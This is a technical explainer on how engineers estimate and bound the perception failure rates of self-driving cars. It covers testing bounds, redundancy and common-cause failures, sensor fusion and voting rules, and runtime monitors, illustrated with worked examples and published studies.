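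They then estimated from drone recordings of German motorways that a miss would be dangerous about 20% of the time. With the frame count, their model predicts a severe collision every 25 minutes. The same calculation with the three separate misses gives one every 2.3 hours. Both intervals are far shorter than the human benchmark of 130,000 hours, but this was a single-sensor research detector that missed about 10% of objects. Three events are also too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.3 misses per hour.

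### How much failure-free testing is enough?

Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability *p*. If the encounters are independent, it passes *n* of them without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence once a failure-free run of that length would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ.

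To show that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers therefore need about 30 million hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, engineers need about 47 million hours in total. Even a car ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of failing the 30-million-hour test.

Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap". By the formula above, the blocked-lane example needs six million failure-free encounters, but they give a figure of two million. They estimate the failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which is the average of its possible values after testing, assuming that all values were equally likely beforehand. After two million failure-free trials, this average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, but there is still a 37% chance that the true value is higher. Even two million trials are impractical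 on a test track, since at one per minute they would take almost four years without a break.

The bound also holds only if test conditions represent later use. Thirty million hours in sunny weather provide little evidence about snow. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check this. The method uses recordings to estimate a range for the probability of each perception error, then calculates the highest risk that these ranges allow. Given data from a new environment, it computes the probability that the error rates there still lie within the ranges. If that probability is low, the safety guarantee is no longer reliable there. The method reliably recognised changed conditions in two small simulated tasks, including one in which a toy car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. It cannot assess an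 environment without data from it.

The trials must be independent too. Driving past the same parked van 1,000 times in one afternoon doesn't count as 1,000 separate tests, because the conditions barely change. Finally, the software must stay the same throughout, because an update can introduce new errors, and hours driven before it then no longer count in full.

### How rare would misses have to be?

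Jay Lala, who leads a vehicle dependability project in an international working group on fault-tolerant computing, estimated the miss rate at which a self-driving car would be no more dangerous than a human driver (*Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). He started from the United States rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving and assumed 10 safety-critical decisions per hour in easy conditions and 100 in difficult ones, such as city traffic at night. A typical decision is whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a person.

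tolerable misses per decision = deaths per hour / decisions per hour

This gives a miss rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in easy conditions (one miss in about 18 million decisions) and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in difficult ones (one in about 180 million). Lala compares these with rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, which he describes as excellent for most machine-learning algorithms. Those rates are 1,800 to 180,000 times higher.

He assumes a single sensor and treats every miss as fatal. If only one miss in 100 killed someone, the tolerable rate would be 100 times higher. He also attributes all road deaths to failures of human perception, and points out that the requirement becomes stricter if perception causes only some of them. The number of decisions per hour is a guess, and he thinks it is closer to one every few seconds in very difficult driving. At one every four seconds, the tolerable rate falls to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

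However, dividing the target among more decisions does not shorten the testing needed to prove it. At 10 decisions per hour, engineers need 55 million decisions without a miss, and at 100 per hour they need 550 million. Both take about 5.5 million hours. Lala's estimate is still useful for showing how far a single network falls short.

### Measuring the parts

Werling and colleagues reduce testing by measuring components separately and calculating the risk of the whole system. They divide the total risk that BMW accepts among hazardous scenarios, some of which need no testing. For example, trees fall in front of cars so rarely that the developers can accept the risk even if the car never reacts.

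For other scenarios, they use redundancy. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The formula from BMW's framework puts their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

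*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that defeats two sensors at once, the true probability is at least nine times the calculated one, and 1,000 test encounters would most likely not include that condition.

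The researchers also get more information from each test by recording the distance at which a sensor first detects an obstacle. A pass-or-fail result would treat a slightly late detection like a complete miss, although the car might still slow down considerably. Engineers can fit a curve to the measured distances and estimate how often detection would be dangerously late, even if this never happened in a test. The estimate depends on the shape of the curve for very late detections, where engineers have the least data.

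### A small network with fog

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Suppose fog makes a car more likely to fail to detect a pedestrian. Fog also makes a collision more likely after a missed detection, because the pedestrian sees the car later and has less time to step back. The network then has arrows from fog to missed detection, from missed detection to collision, and directly from fog to collision.

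| Weather | Share of encounters | P(miss) | P(collision after a miss) | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 0.1% | 10% | 98 |
| Fog | 2% | 5% | 40% | 400 |

The clear-weather figure is 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 98. The same calculation for fog gives 400, for a total of 498 collisions per million encounters. Multiplying the average miss rate (0.198%) by the average probability of a collision after a miss (10.6%) would give only 210. The real risk is 2.4 times as high because misses are more common in fog, where they are also more likely to lead to a collision.

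Engineers can also use the network to compare remedies. Halving the miss rate in clear weather would prevent 49 collisions per million encounters, while keeping the car out of fog would reduce the total to about 100. They can measure each entry separately, using weather records for the share of fog, a test track with dummies for the miss rates, and simulation for the probability of a collision. In 400 staged encounters in fog, the car would miss the dummy about 20 times, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate there.

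A fault tree normally treats its basic events as independent and as either true or false. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) show why these limits matter and why the arrows in a Bayesian network have to represent real causes. In one of their examples, which also uses invented data, a camera misses 5.5% of objects overall but only 4.8% in bright scenes. The miss rate is lower in bright scenes because they are mostly sunny, and good weather reduces misses. An engineer who tried to reduce misses by having the software brighten its images would instead raise the overall rate to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. Engineers can calculate such effects from ordinary driving data, but only if they have drawn the arrows correctly. Gansch and colleagues have not yet tested the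 method on a real perception system.

Bayesian networks can also be used to infer the likely cause of an effect. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converted a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network. Given a failure, the probability of occlusion (something hiding the object) was 59% and that of bad weather was 46%. These add up to more than 100% because both can be present together. Such figures need to be compared with normal driving. In the fog example, fog stands out because it is present in 80% of collisions but only 2% of encounters. If something hid the object in 59% of all encounters, occlusion would not explain the failures.

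### How often does each condition occur in use?

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, researchers from British universities and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory use such a profile to estimate the probability that a network misclassifies a randomly chosen input. Put simply, they divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate:

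P(misclassification) = sum over all regions of (share of use × share of inputs misclassified)

One way to find the share of errors in a region of inputs is to examine how the network responds to small variations of an input as well as to the input itself. Ordinary test statistics leave out this evidence about robustness.

The weighting of conditions alone can change the result considerably. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it misses 4.5%. The same network would miss 1.7% in a commuter car that encounters 10% of its pedestrians at night, and 6.6% in a delivery van that encounters 80% of its pedestrians at night.

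Estimating the profile is the hard part. Even the distribution of speeds on German motorways kept changing as Oboril and colleagues added files from 150 hours of drone recordings, and a profile of camera images has to cover far more than speed. The resulting failure probability is per input, so if the inputs are successive frames, engineers still have to work out how long an error lasts.

The researchers distinguish this kind of assessment from debug testing, in which engineers try to find as many errors as possible. A test set full of difficult images is good for debugging, but its error rate does not show how often the network will fail on the road.

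### Can simulation and hard scenarios replace miles?

Engineers can use hard scenarios to estimate risk if they correct for how often each one occurs. In the fog example, they could run half of their tests in fog, get a miss rate of 2.55%, and then weight the fog results by 2% and the clear ones by 98% to get the correct 0.198%. This requires much less driving, but they have to know the share of fog. If that share is really 4%, there are about 900 collisions per million encounters instead of 498.

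They also have to choose the right combinations. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor that has to detect a stopped car, using artificial data from a known formula. In the formula, the angle of the stopped car shortens the detection distance only at high speed. Changing one condition at a time in 100 tests did not reveal this effect, because all the tests of the angle took place at low speed. Testing every combination of high and low values, which took 96 tests, did reveal it.

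Simulation can run far more encounters than a test track can. For the blocked lane, the researchers drew 100,000 random combinations of speed, position, detection distance and other factors, and calculated the probability of injury for each. The detection distances came from a statistical model of the sensors, so the researchers did not need realistic images. The simulated system caused about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, roughly seven times the rate used in the example for human drivers. In the simulation, the car's speed contributed most to the risk, so the researchers limited how much faster it could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

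The calculated margin of error was 19%, but it covers only the randomness of the simulated draws. If the sensor model is too optimistic, another million runs will narrow that margin but leave the estimate wrong. Engineers who rely on simulation therefore don't have to assume that they have driven enough, but they do have to assume that the model's errors match those of the real sensors.

None of these methods covers a scenario that nobody has thought of. Data from customers' cars may reveal such scenarios, and Mobileye refers to billions of miles of this data. Werling and colleagues point out that these cars usually have older sensors, so the data show which situations occur but not how well the new system handles them. The zero-failure bound also applies here. If a type of situation has not appeared in one million hours of data, it could still occur up to three times per million hours. If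 the car always crashed in that situation, the crash rate could be up to 30 times the limit of one failure in 10 million hours.

BMW therefore continues to collect evidence after the system goes on sale. In the framework's example, a team works around the clock to examine every emergency stop across the fleet and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot is operating within expected norms, but they give no figures. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each used such a system for 300 hours a year would reach 30 million hours in one year. But by then customers and other road users would already have borne the risk, and the result would apply only to the software version in those cars.

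## How much do extra sensors and extra networks help?

Suppose a car has two perception channels, a camera and a lidar, each with its own network, and each channel misses 1% of the objects it should report. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same object in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000, so adding the lidar makes the car a hundred times less likely to overlook an object. This calculation is correct only if the lidar is no more likely to miss an object when the camera has missed it.

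Channels often have causes of failure in common, such as a shared power supply or mud that covers both sensors. Reliability engineers call the share of a channel's failures that come from common causes the beta factor, β. If each channel fails with probability *p*:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β at 10%, both channels miss 0.1% of objects through common causes and only 0.008% by coincidence. The total is about 1 object in 925, so the lidar reduces misses by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred. A third channel with the same common causes would barely help, because it would not remove the 0.1%.

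Engineers can estimate β for pumps or valves from maintenance records, but they have no comparable records for networks. Two networks can fail together even when they share neither hardware nor developers.

### Why separately developed channels fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained this for ordinary software developed through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of all programs such teams might write that would fail on *x*. For perception, θ(*x*) would be the share of all networks developers might train that would miss the pedestrian in scene *x*.

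Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of the mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

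Suppose each of two networks misses 0.1% of pedestrians in 90% of scenes and 10% in the remaining scenes, which are dark or crowded. Each network then misses 1.09% on average, so if their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.012% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each type of scene, the joint miss rate is 0.9 × (0.1%)² + 0.1 × (10%)², or 0.10%, more than eight times as high. Tests on only hard scenes or only easy scenes would not reveal this dependence, because it appears only when a test includes both.

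This calculation assumes that the same scenes are hard for both channels. Suppose instead that a camera struggles in one tenth of scenes and a radar in a different tenth, with the same miss rates as before. Every scene is then easy for at least one of them, and joint misses fall to 0.002%, a sixth of the rate expected under independence. This is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensors, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the hard scenes overlap. If just 1% of all scenes are hard for both sensors (and 9% for each one alone), joint misses rise to 0.012%, the same as under independence.

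### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

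In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet in some cases, eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of seeing one such case in a million tests would have been below one in a billion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog.

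When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The size of the effect may not carry over to industry, because most of the students had only a few months of work experience. A version also counted as failing if any intermediate result was wrong, even if its launch decision was right.

AI systems that write code show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 versions written using different agents, models and programming languages had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

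### Do neural networks make the same mistakes?

Copying one network onto a second computer protects only against computer failure. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype safety controller for industrial robots with two computing units that work in parallel. One can keep protecting people while the other restarts, assuming only one fault occurs at a time.

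To protect against mistakes by the network itself, developers try to make networks differ. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how much this helps. They express shared errors as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two networks with the same failure probability:

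P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, a correlation of 0.1 has almost the same effect as a beta factor of 10%.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied the training images, the architecture (how the layers are arranged) and the method for choosing random starting values. The table gives the correlations and the share of images that both networks got wrong, which is calculated from the formula above and the networks' average accuracy.

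| Difference between the two networks | Letters: correlation | Letters: both wrong | Photos: correlation | Photos: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Starting values | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

Only training the networks on separate images noticeably lowered the correlation. But it also made each network less accurate, so the share of images that both got wrong did not fall, and for the photographs it rose. A low correlation is therefore a poor goal in itself, because two inaccurate networks can have a lower correlation than two accurate ones and still miss more of the same objects.

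Agreement between the networks was also a poor sign that they were right. On the eighth of the images where the two networks were most certain, the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Such errors are probably rare, and some may come from wrong labels, but comparing the two outputs would not reveal them.

Gottschalk and colleagues then changed the training to penalise shared errors. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from 91% to about 72%.

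A second architecture helps more when its design differs more from the first. In the letter experiment, the second architecture had only one extra layer. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. For FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, the figure was 7.1%. The two pairs made about the same total number of errors, so the difference comes from how often both detectors in a pair were wrong on the same object. If the detectors within each pair are about equally accurate, the correlation between their errors is roughly 0.7 for the similar pair and 0.2 for the dissimilar one. Even the dissimilar pair shared almost twice as many errors as it would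 if the errors were independent.

### Different views and different training data

Giving each network a different input can further reduce how often they fail together. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks the same image of a letter, each was wrong about 9% of the time, and all five were wrong together about 4% of the time. They then used three-dimensional digits and showed each of five networks the digit from a different angle. These networks were wrong 25% of the time on average, but all five were wrong together only 3% of the time. The failure rate therefore fell eightfold from one network to all five with different views, compared with roughly twofold with identical images. If the errors on the digits had been independent, all five networks would have been wrong together about 0.1% of the time.

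Nagao and Machida seem to have found the opposite. At least one output was right for 90% of objects when five cameras fed one network, and for 96% when five different networks used one camera. But the five cameras all faced forward and were within 60 centimetres of the central one, so their images were very similar. Nagao and Machida also scored every camera against the objects visible to the central one, which probably made the others look worse than they were.

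None of these experiments compares a camera with a lidar or a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to sensors that differ physically, and a radar differs from a camera much more than two views of a digit differ from each other. But sensors that measure different things may still depend on the same training data. If annotators label lidar scans by looking at the camera images, a pedestrian they overlook is unlabeled in both training sets.

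Keeping training data separate can also limit how good each network gets. Developers who find a difficult scene will want to add it to both datasets, which improves each network but makes the two more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off for ordinary programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), there is little practical advice on training diverse channels efficiently.

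Engineers also can't easily prove that the channels are diverse enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing with 95% confidence that a correlation is below *r* takes about 4/*r*² joint trials, even if the true correlation is zero. In the earlier example from BMW's framework, a camera, a lidar and a radar each missed about 0.2% of pedestrians. The correlation between their misses would have to be about 0.002 or lower to be negligible, and showing this would take about a million encounters. Testing the sensors separately was meant to avoid tests that large.

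### Early fusion, late fusion and voting

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors. In early fusion, a single network receives the data from all sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and software merges the resulting object lists. Many designs lie between these two and combine partly processed data inside the network.

Early fusion can detect an object even when the evidence from each sensor is too weak on its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dark shape is a pedestrian (odds of 1 to 9), and that the camera and the lidar each provide evidence that multiplies these odds by six. Either sensor alone raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the vehicle needs 50% to report a pedestrian, neither sensor reports one, so late fusion that merges only finished detections misses the pedestrian. Early fusion combines the evidence from both sensors,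 which raises the odds to 36 to 9, or 80%, and the network detects the pedestrian.

Early fusion leaves only one network, so no other channel can correct its errors. One faulty sensor may also spoil the whole output, especially if the training data included no such faults. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that engineers can test such a design only as a whole, so they can't reduce the testing effort by testing each channel separately.

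Late fusion needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose three channels each miss 1% of pedestrians and each report a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes. These are the results of three possible rules:

| Vehicle reacts if | Misses, independent channels | Misses with a beta factor of 10% | False alarms, independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel reports a pedestrian | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 2.97% |
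| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 2.97% | 2.77% | 0.0001% |

Reacting to any single channel gives the fewest misses but lets through every channel's false alarms. A car passes far more empty road than pedestrians, so false alarms soon outnumber misses. With 1,000 empty scenes for every pedestrian, the car would brake unnecessarily about 30 times per pedestrian under this rule, and 0.3 times if two channels had to agree. Common causes of failure also remove most of the rule's advantage, leaving it with only slightly fewer misses than a majority vote.

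A majority vote can make misses more likely in the hardest scenes. If 60% of the networks that developers might train would miss a certain pedestrian, a majority of three randomly chosen networks would miss the pedestrian 65% of the time.

Two channels cannot form a majority, so a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is correct. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that switch to a safe state when this happens. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnects if its two programs disagree for too long, because the crew can land without it. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red. A car on a motorway has no equally simple safe state.

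Adding a sensor does not always add redundancy. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, uses its camera network only to check objects that its radar has already detected. This check reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely, because the car brakes only if both sensors detect the pedestrian. If each sensor independently misses 1% of pedestrians, the system misses about 2%.

Nagao and Machida also measured how much voting improves detection in practice. YOLOv8n alone had an average precision of 0.522 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding three other detectors and accepting objects that at least half of the four reported raised the score to 0.609, but adding a fifth detector lowered it to 0.559. RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588 alone, and the best of all 35 combinations of three detectors scored only 0.593. At least one of the five detectors was right for 96% of objects, but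 a voting rule cannot identify which one.

### How well did fusion tolerate faulty sensors?

The fault simulations by Tian and colleagues also test late fusion, because Apollo processes camera images and lidar scans with separate networks and then merges the results. The simulations covered 16 types of camera fault and 8 of lidar fault. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which a fault caused a safety violation, averaged over ten repetitions.

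| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor displaced on its mount | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Noise from faulty electronics | 33.3 | 51.0 |
| Average over all fault types | 14 | 77 |

Even the least harmful lidar fault caused more violations than the most harmful camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). Apollo relies on its lidar to locate obstacles, so its two sensors cannot replace each other.

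The researchers describe Apollo as fairly tolerant of an ageing lidar and suggest that it can rely more on other sensors as the lidar gets worse. Their results support this only weakly, since losing laser beams still led to violations in 61 of 100 scenarios. They also injected each fault into separate drives, so the experiment could not show whether Apollo adapts over months.

They also tested strong light that affected the camera and lidar at once. This clearly increased the number of violations, because both sensors lost data and neither could fill the gap. On a real vehicle, they shone a bright flashlight at both sensors and reproduced 92% of the violations they had selected from the simulation, the highest share of any fault they tried. They chose only scenarios in which the simulated car had already failed, so the 92% is not a failure rate.

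These tests show how the fused system reacts to faults. They don't show how much better it is than a single-sensor system, because the team didn't run the same scenarios with a camera-only or lidar-only version of Apollo.

### Should a car rely on cameras alone?

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021 and based its driver-assistance software on cameras. The company argued that conflicting radar data had made perception worse. If the radar wrongly detects a bridge as a stopped vehicle and the software uses that reading, the car brakes unnecessarily. If the software usually favors the camera data instead, the radar contributes little. Tesla also pointed out that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for them.

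Some evidence supports the claim that an extra sensor can do harm. When Nagao and Machida added four off-centre cameras to the central one, the average precision of the combined output fell from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387, depending on the voting rule. In Apollo, a displaced lidar led to violations although the camera was working properly. But neither experiment included a radar, and in both the software had no way to determine which source was reliable. Software with accurate information about each sensor's reliability in each situation could ignore the radar whenever it was misleading. Tesla's argument is therefore stronger against particular radars and fusion software than against radar in general.

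The argument for radar is that it keeps working in darkness, fog and low sun, where cameras do not. Adding more cameras is a poor substitute because the same glare can affect several of them, and they may all feed the same network. The US road safety agency has investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility. Human drivers also rely on sight, but they crash in fog too, so comparing cameras with them offers limited reassurance.

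An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a camera misses 0.5% of stopped vehicles in good visibility and 20% in glare or fog, which make up 2% of scenes. It raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. A radar misses 5% of stopped vehicles in any conditions, independently of the camera, and raises ten false alarms per 1,000 hours.

| Rule | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms per 1,000 hours |
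|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.89% | 1 |
| React to either sensor | 0.04% | 11 |
| React to the radar as well, but only in glare or fog | 0.51% | 1.2 |

A car that reacts to either sensor has a twentieth as many misses but 11 times as many false alarms, and drivers might well consider it worse. Using the radar only in glare or fog prevents 95% of the misses in those conditions, with a small increase in false alarms.

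The best rule depends on the real miss and false-alarm rates. A fair test would run the same car with and without radar on the same roads and count both kinds of error, but neither Tesla nor its critics seem to have published one. The selective rule works only if the car can detect when its camera has become unreliable.

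## Can a monitor tell that perception has degraded?

A runtime monitor has to detect when a camera has become unreliable, which is hard because the car has no correct list of objects to compare with its own. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers use changes in the data as a substitute for measured errors. A monitor therefore looks for signs that tend to accompany errors, and it misses errors that occur without them.

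### Five kinds of monitor

Sensor health checks examine the signal before it reaches the network. Ordinary diagnostics confirm that an image arrived intact, and more advanced checks also examine its content. Software can find dirt on a lens by comparing successive images while the car is moving, because the scene shifts but the dirt stays in the same place. It can also count a lidar's reflections from the road surface at a fixed distance, where a slow decline over months suggests an ageing laser. These checks cannot detect an error that the network makes on a perfect image, and they can also be wrong about the sensor. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving bug falsely flags dirty cameras, demands service*, reports that a software update flagged clean cameras as dirty and told owners to book a service appointment. Tesla confirmed the bug.

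A second kind of monitor checks whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway, rolls by no more than 10 degrees, and stays within four similar limits. Engineers can verify such rules easily, but a rule is useful only if the vehicle can measure the condition. The landing system was meant for clear daylight, but the data contained no weather information, so the monitor could not detect fog.

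Other monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data. The one in the landing study computes four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It learns the usual range of each number from the training images and rejects an image if any number falls outside its range. This works for overexposure or heavy noise. An unfamiliar object on a sunny road barely changes the four numbers, so detecting it takes a method that also examines the content. One such method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

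Uncertainty estimates come from the perception network itself. The simplest is the network's confidence score. An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and measures how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar measure by running one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off. Dario and colleagues used a related method that records the range of certain internal values during correct detections. If a value was always between 2 and 5 in those detections and is now 9, the monitor rejects the new detection. These methods fail when the network makes a mistake with the same confidence and internal values as a correct answer. Most also need a detection to examine, so they cannot flag a missed pedestrian.

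Consistency checks compare outputs with one another. They can flag physically impossible changes, such as a pedestrian vanishing between two frames or jumping five metres in a tenth of a second. They can also compare sensors. If the radar reports an object in the lane and the camera does not, one of them is wrong. In the Tempe crash, a check across frames could have flagged an object whose label kept changing. Consistency checks would not help with a pedestrian whom every sensor misses in every frame.

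Engineers can also check consistency without a list of objects. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. The monitor measures how far the current image's numbers are from those of reference images and applies rules about the order of events, such as that a robot's gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The researchers tested this on robot tasks, so its value for driving is unknown.

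The table shows how the five kinds would typically perform on some failures of a car's camera channel. Actual products vary.

| Failure | Sensor health | Design domain | Unfamiliar input | Uncertainty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on part of the lens | Usually detects it | No | Often | Sometimes | If another sensor covers the area |
| Dense fog | Sometimes | If the car measures visibility | Often | Sometimes | If radar reports objects that the camera misses |
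| Unknown type of vehicle on a clear day | No | No | Only if it examines content | Sometimes | If another sensor detects the vehicle |
| Missed pedestrian in an ordinary scene | No | No | No | Rarely | If another sensor detects the pedestrian or the detection flickers |
| Camera turned on its mount | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, by comparison with lidar or a map |

### What did the monitors achieve in the landing study?

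Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a runway detector, one checking the design domain, one checking for unfamiliar input and one checking the detector's internal values. They trained the detector, a small model called YOLOv5n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct one (intersection over union) was below 70%. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

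Three measures describe what a monitor adds, each as a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the output anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, because the monitor either rejects or accepts each error. The last column of the table, derived from the other figures, shows how often the network is wrong on the images that the monitor accepts.

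| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

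Together, the three monitors cut the share of images with an undetected error by 48%, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so, and the network had got three-quarters of those right. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have cut undetected errors by 41%. The network's output was therefore only slightly more trustworthy on the images the monitors accepted than on all images.

Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance. It rejected 10.6% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. The design-domain monitor rejected 20.5% and caught 23%.

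This comparison is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor. The test set included images taken outside the permitted approach, which this monitor is meant to reject even when the network is right about them. The researchers also judged each image separately, while a real aircraft records a sequence that a monitor could check for contradictions. They deliberately used simple methods to illustrate the three types. Even so, they conclude that too little of the system's output remains usable for a safety-critical application.

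### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

A network can be right about an image unlike any in its training data and wrong about an ordinary one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. A monitor can measure how unfamiliar an image is using only the image and the training data, but it needs the correct answer to confirm an error.

A second experiment in the landing study shows how far the two can diverge. Dario and colleagues degraded the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity each, and ran the unfamiliar-input monitor on the degraded images.

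| Images | Network wrong | Monitor rejects | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Strongest fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Mildest noise | 32% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 39% | 19% | 16% |

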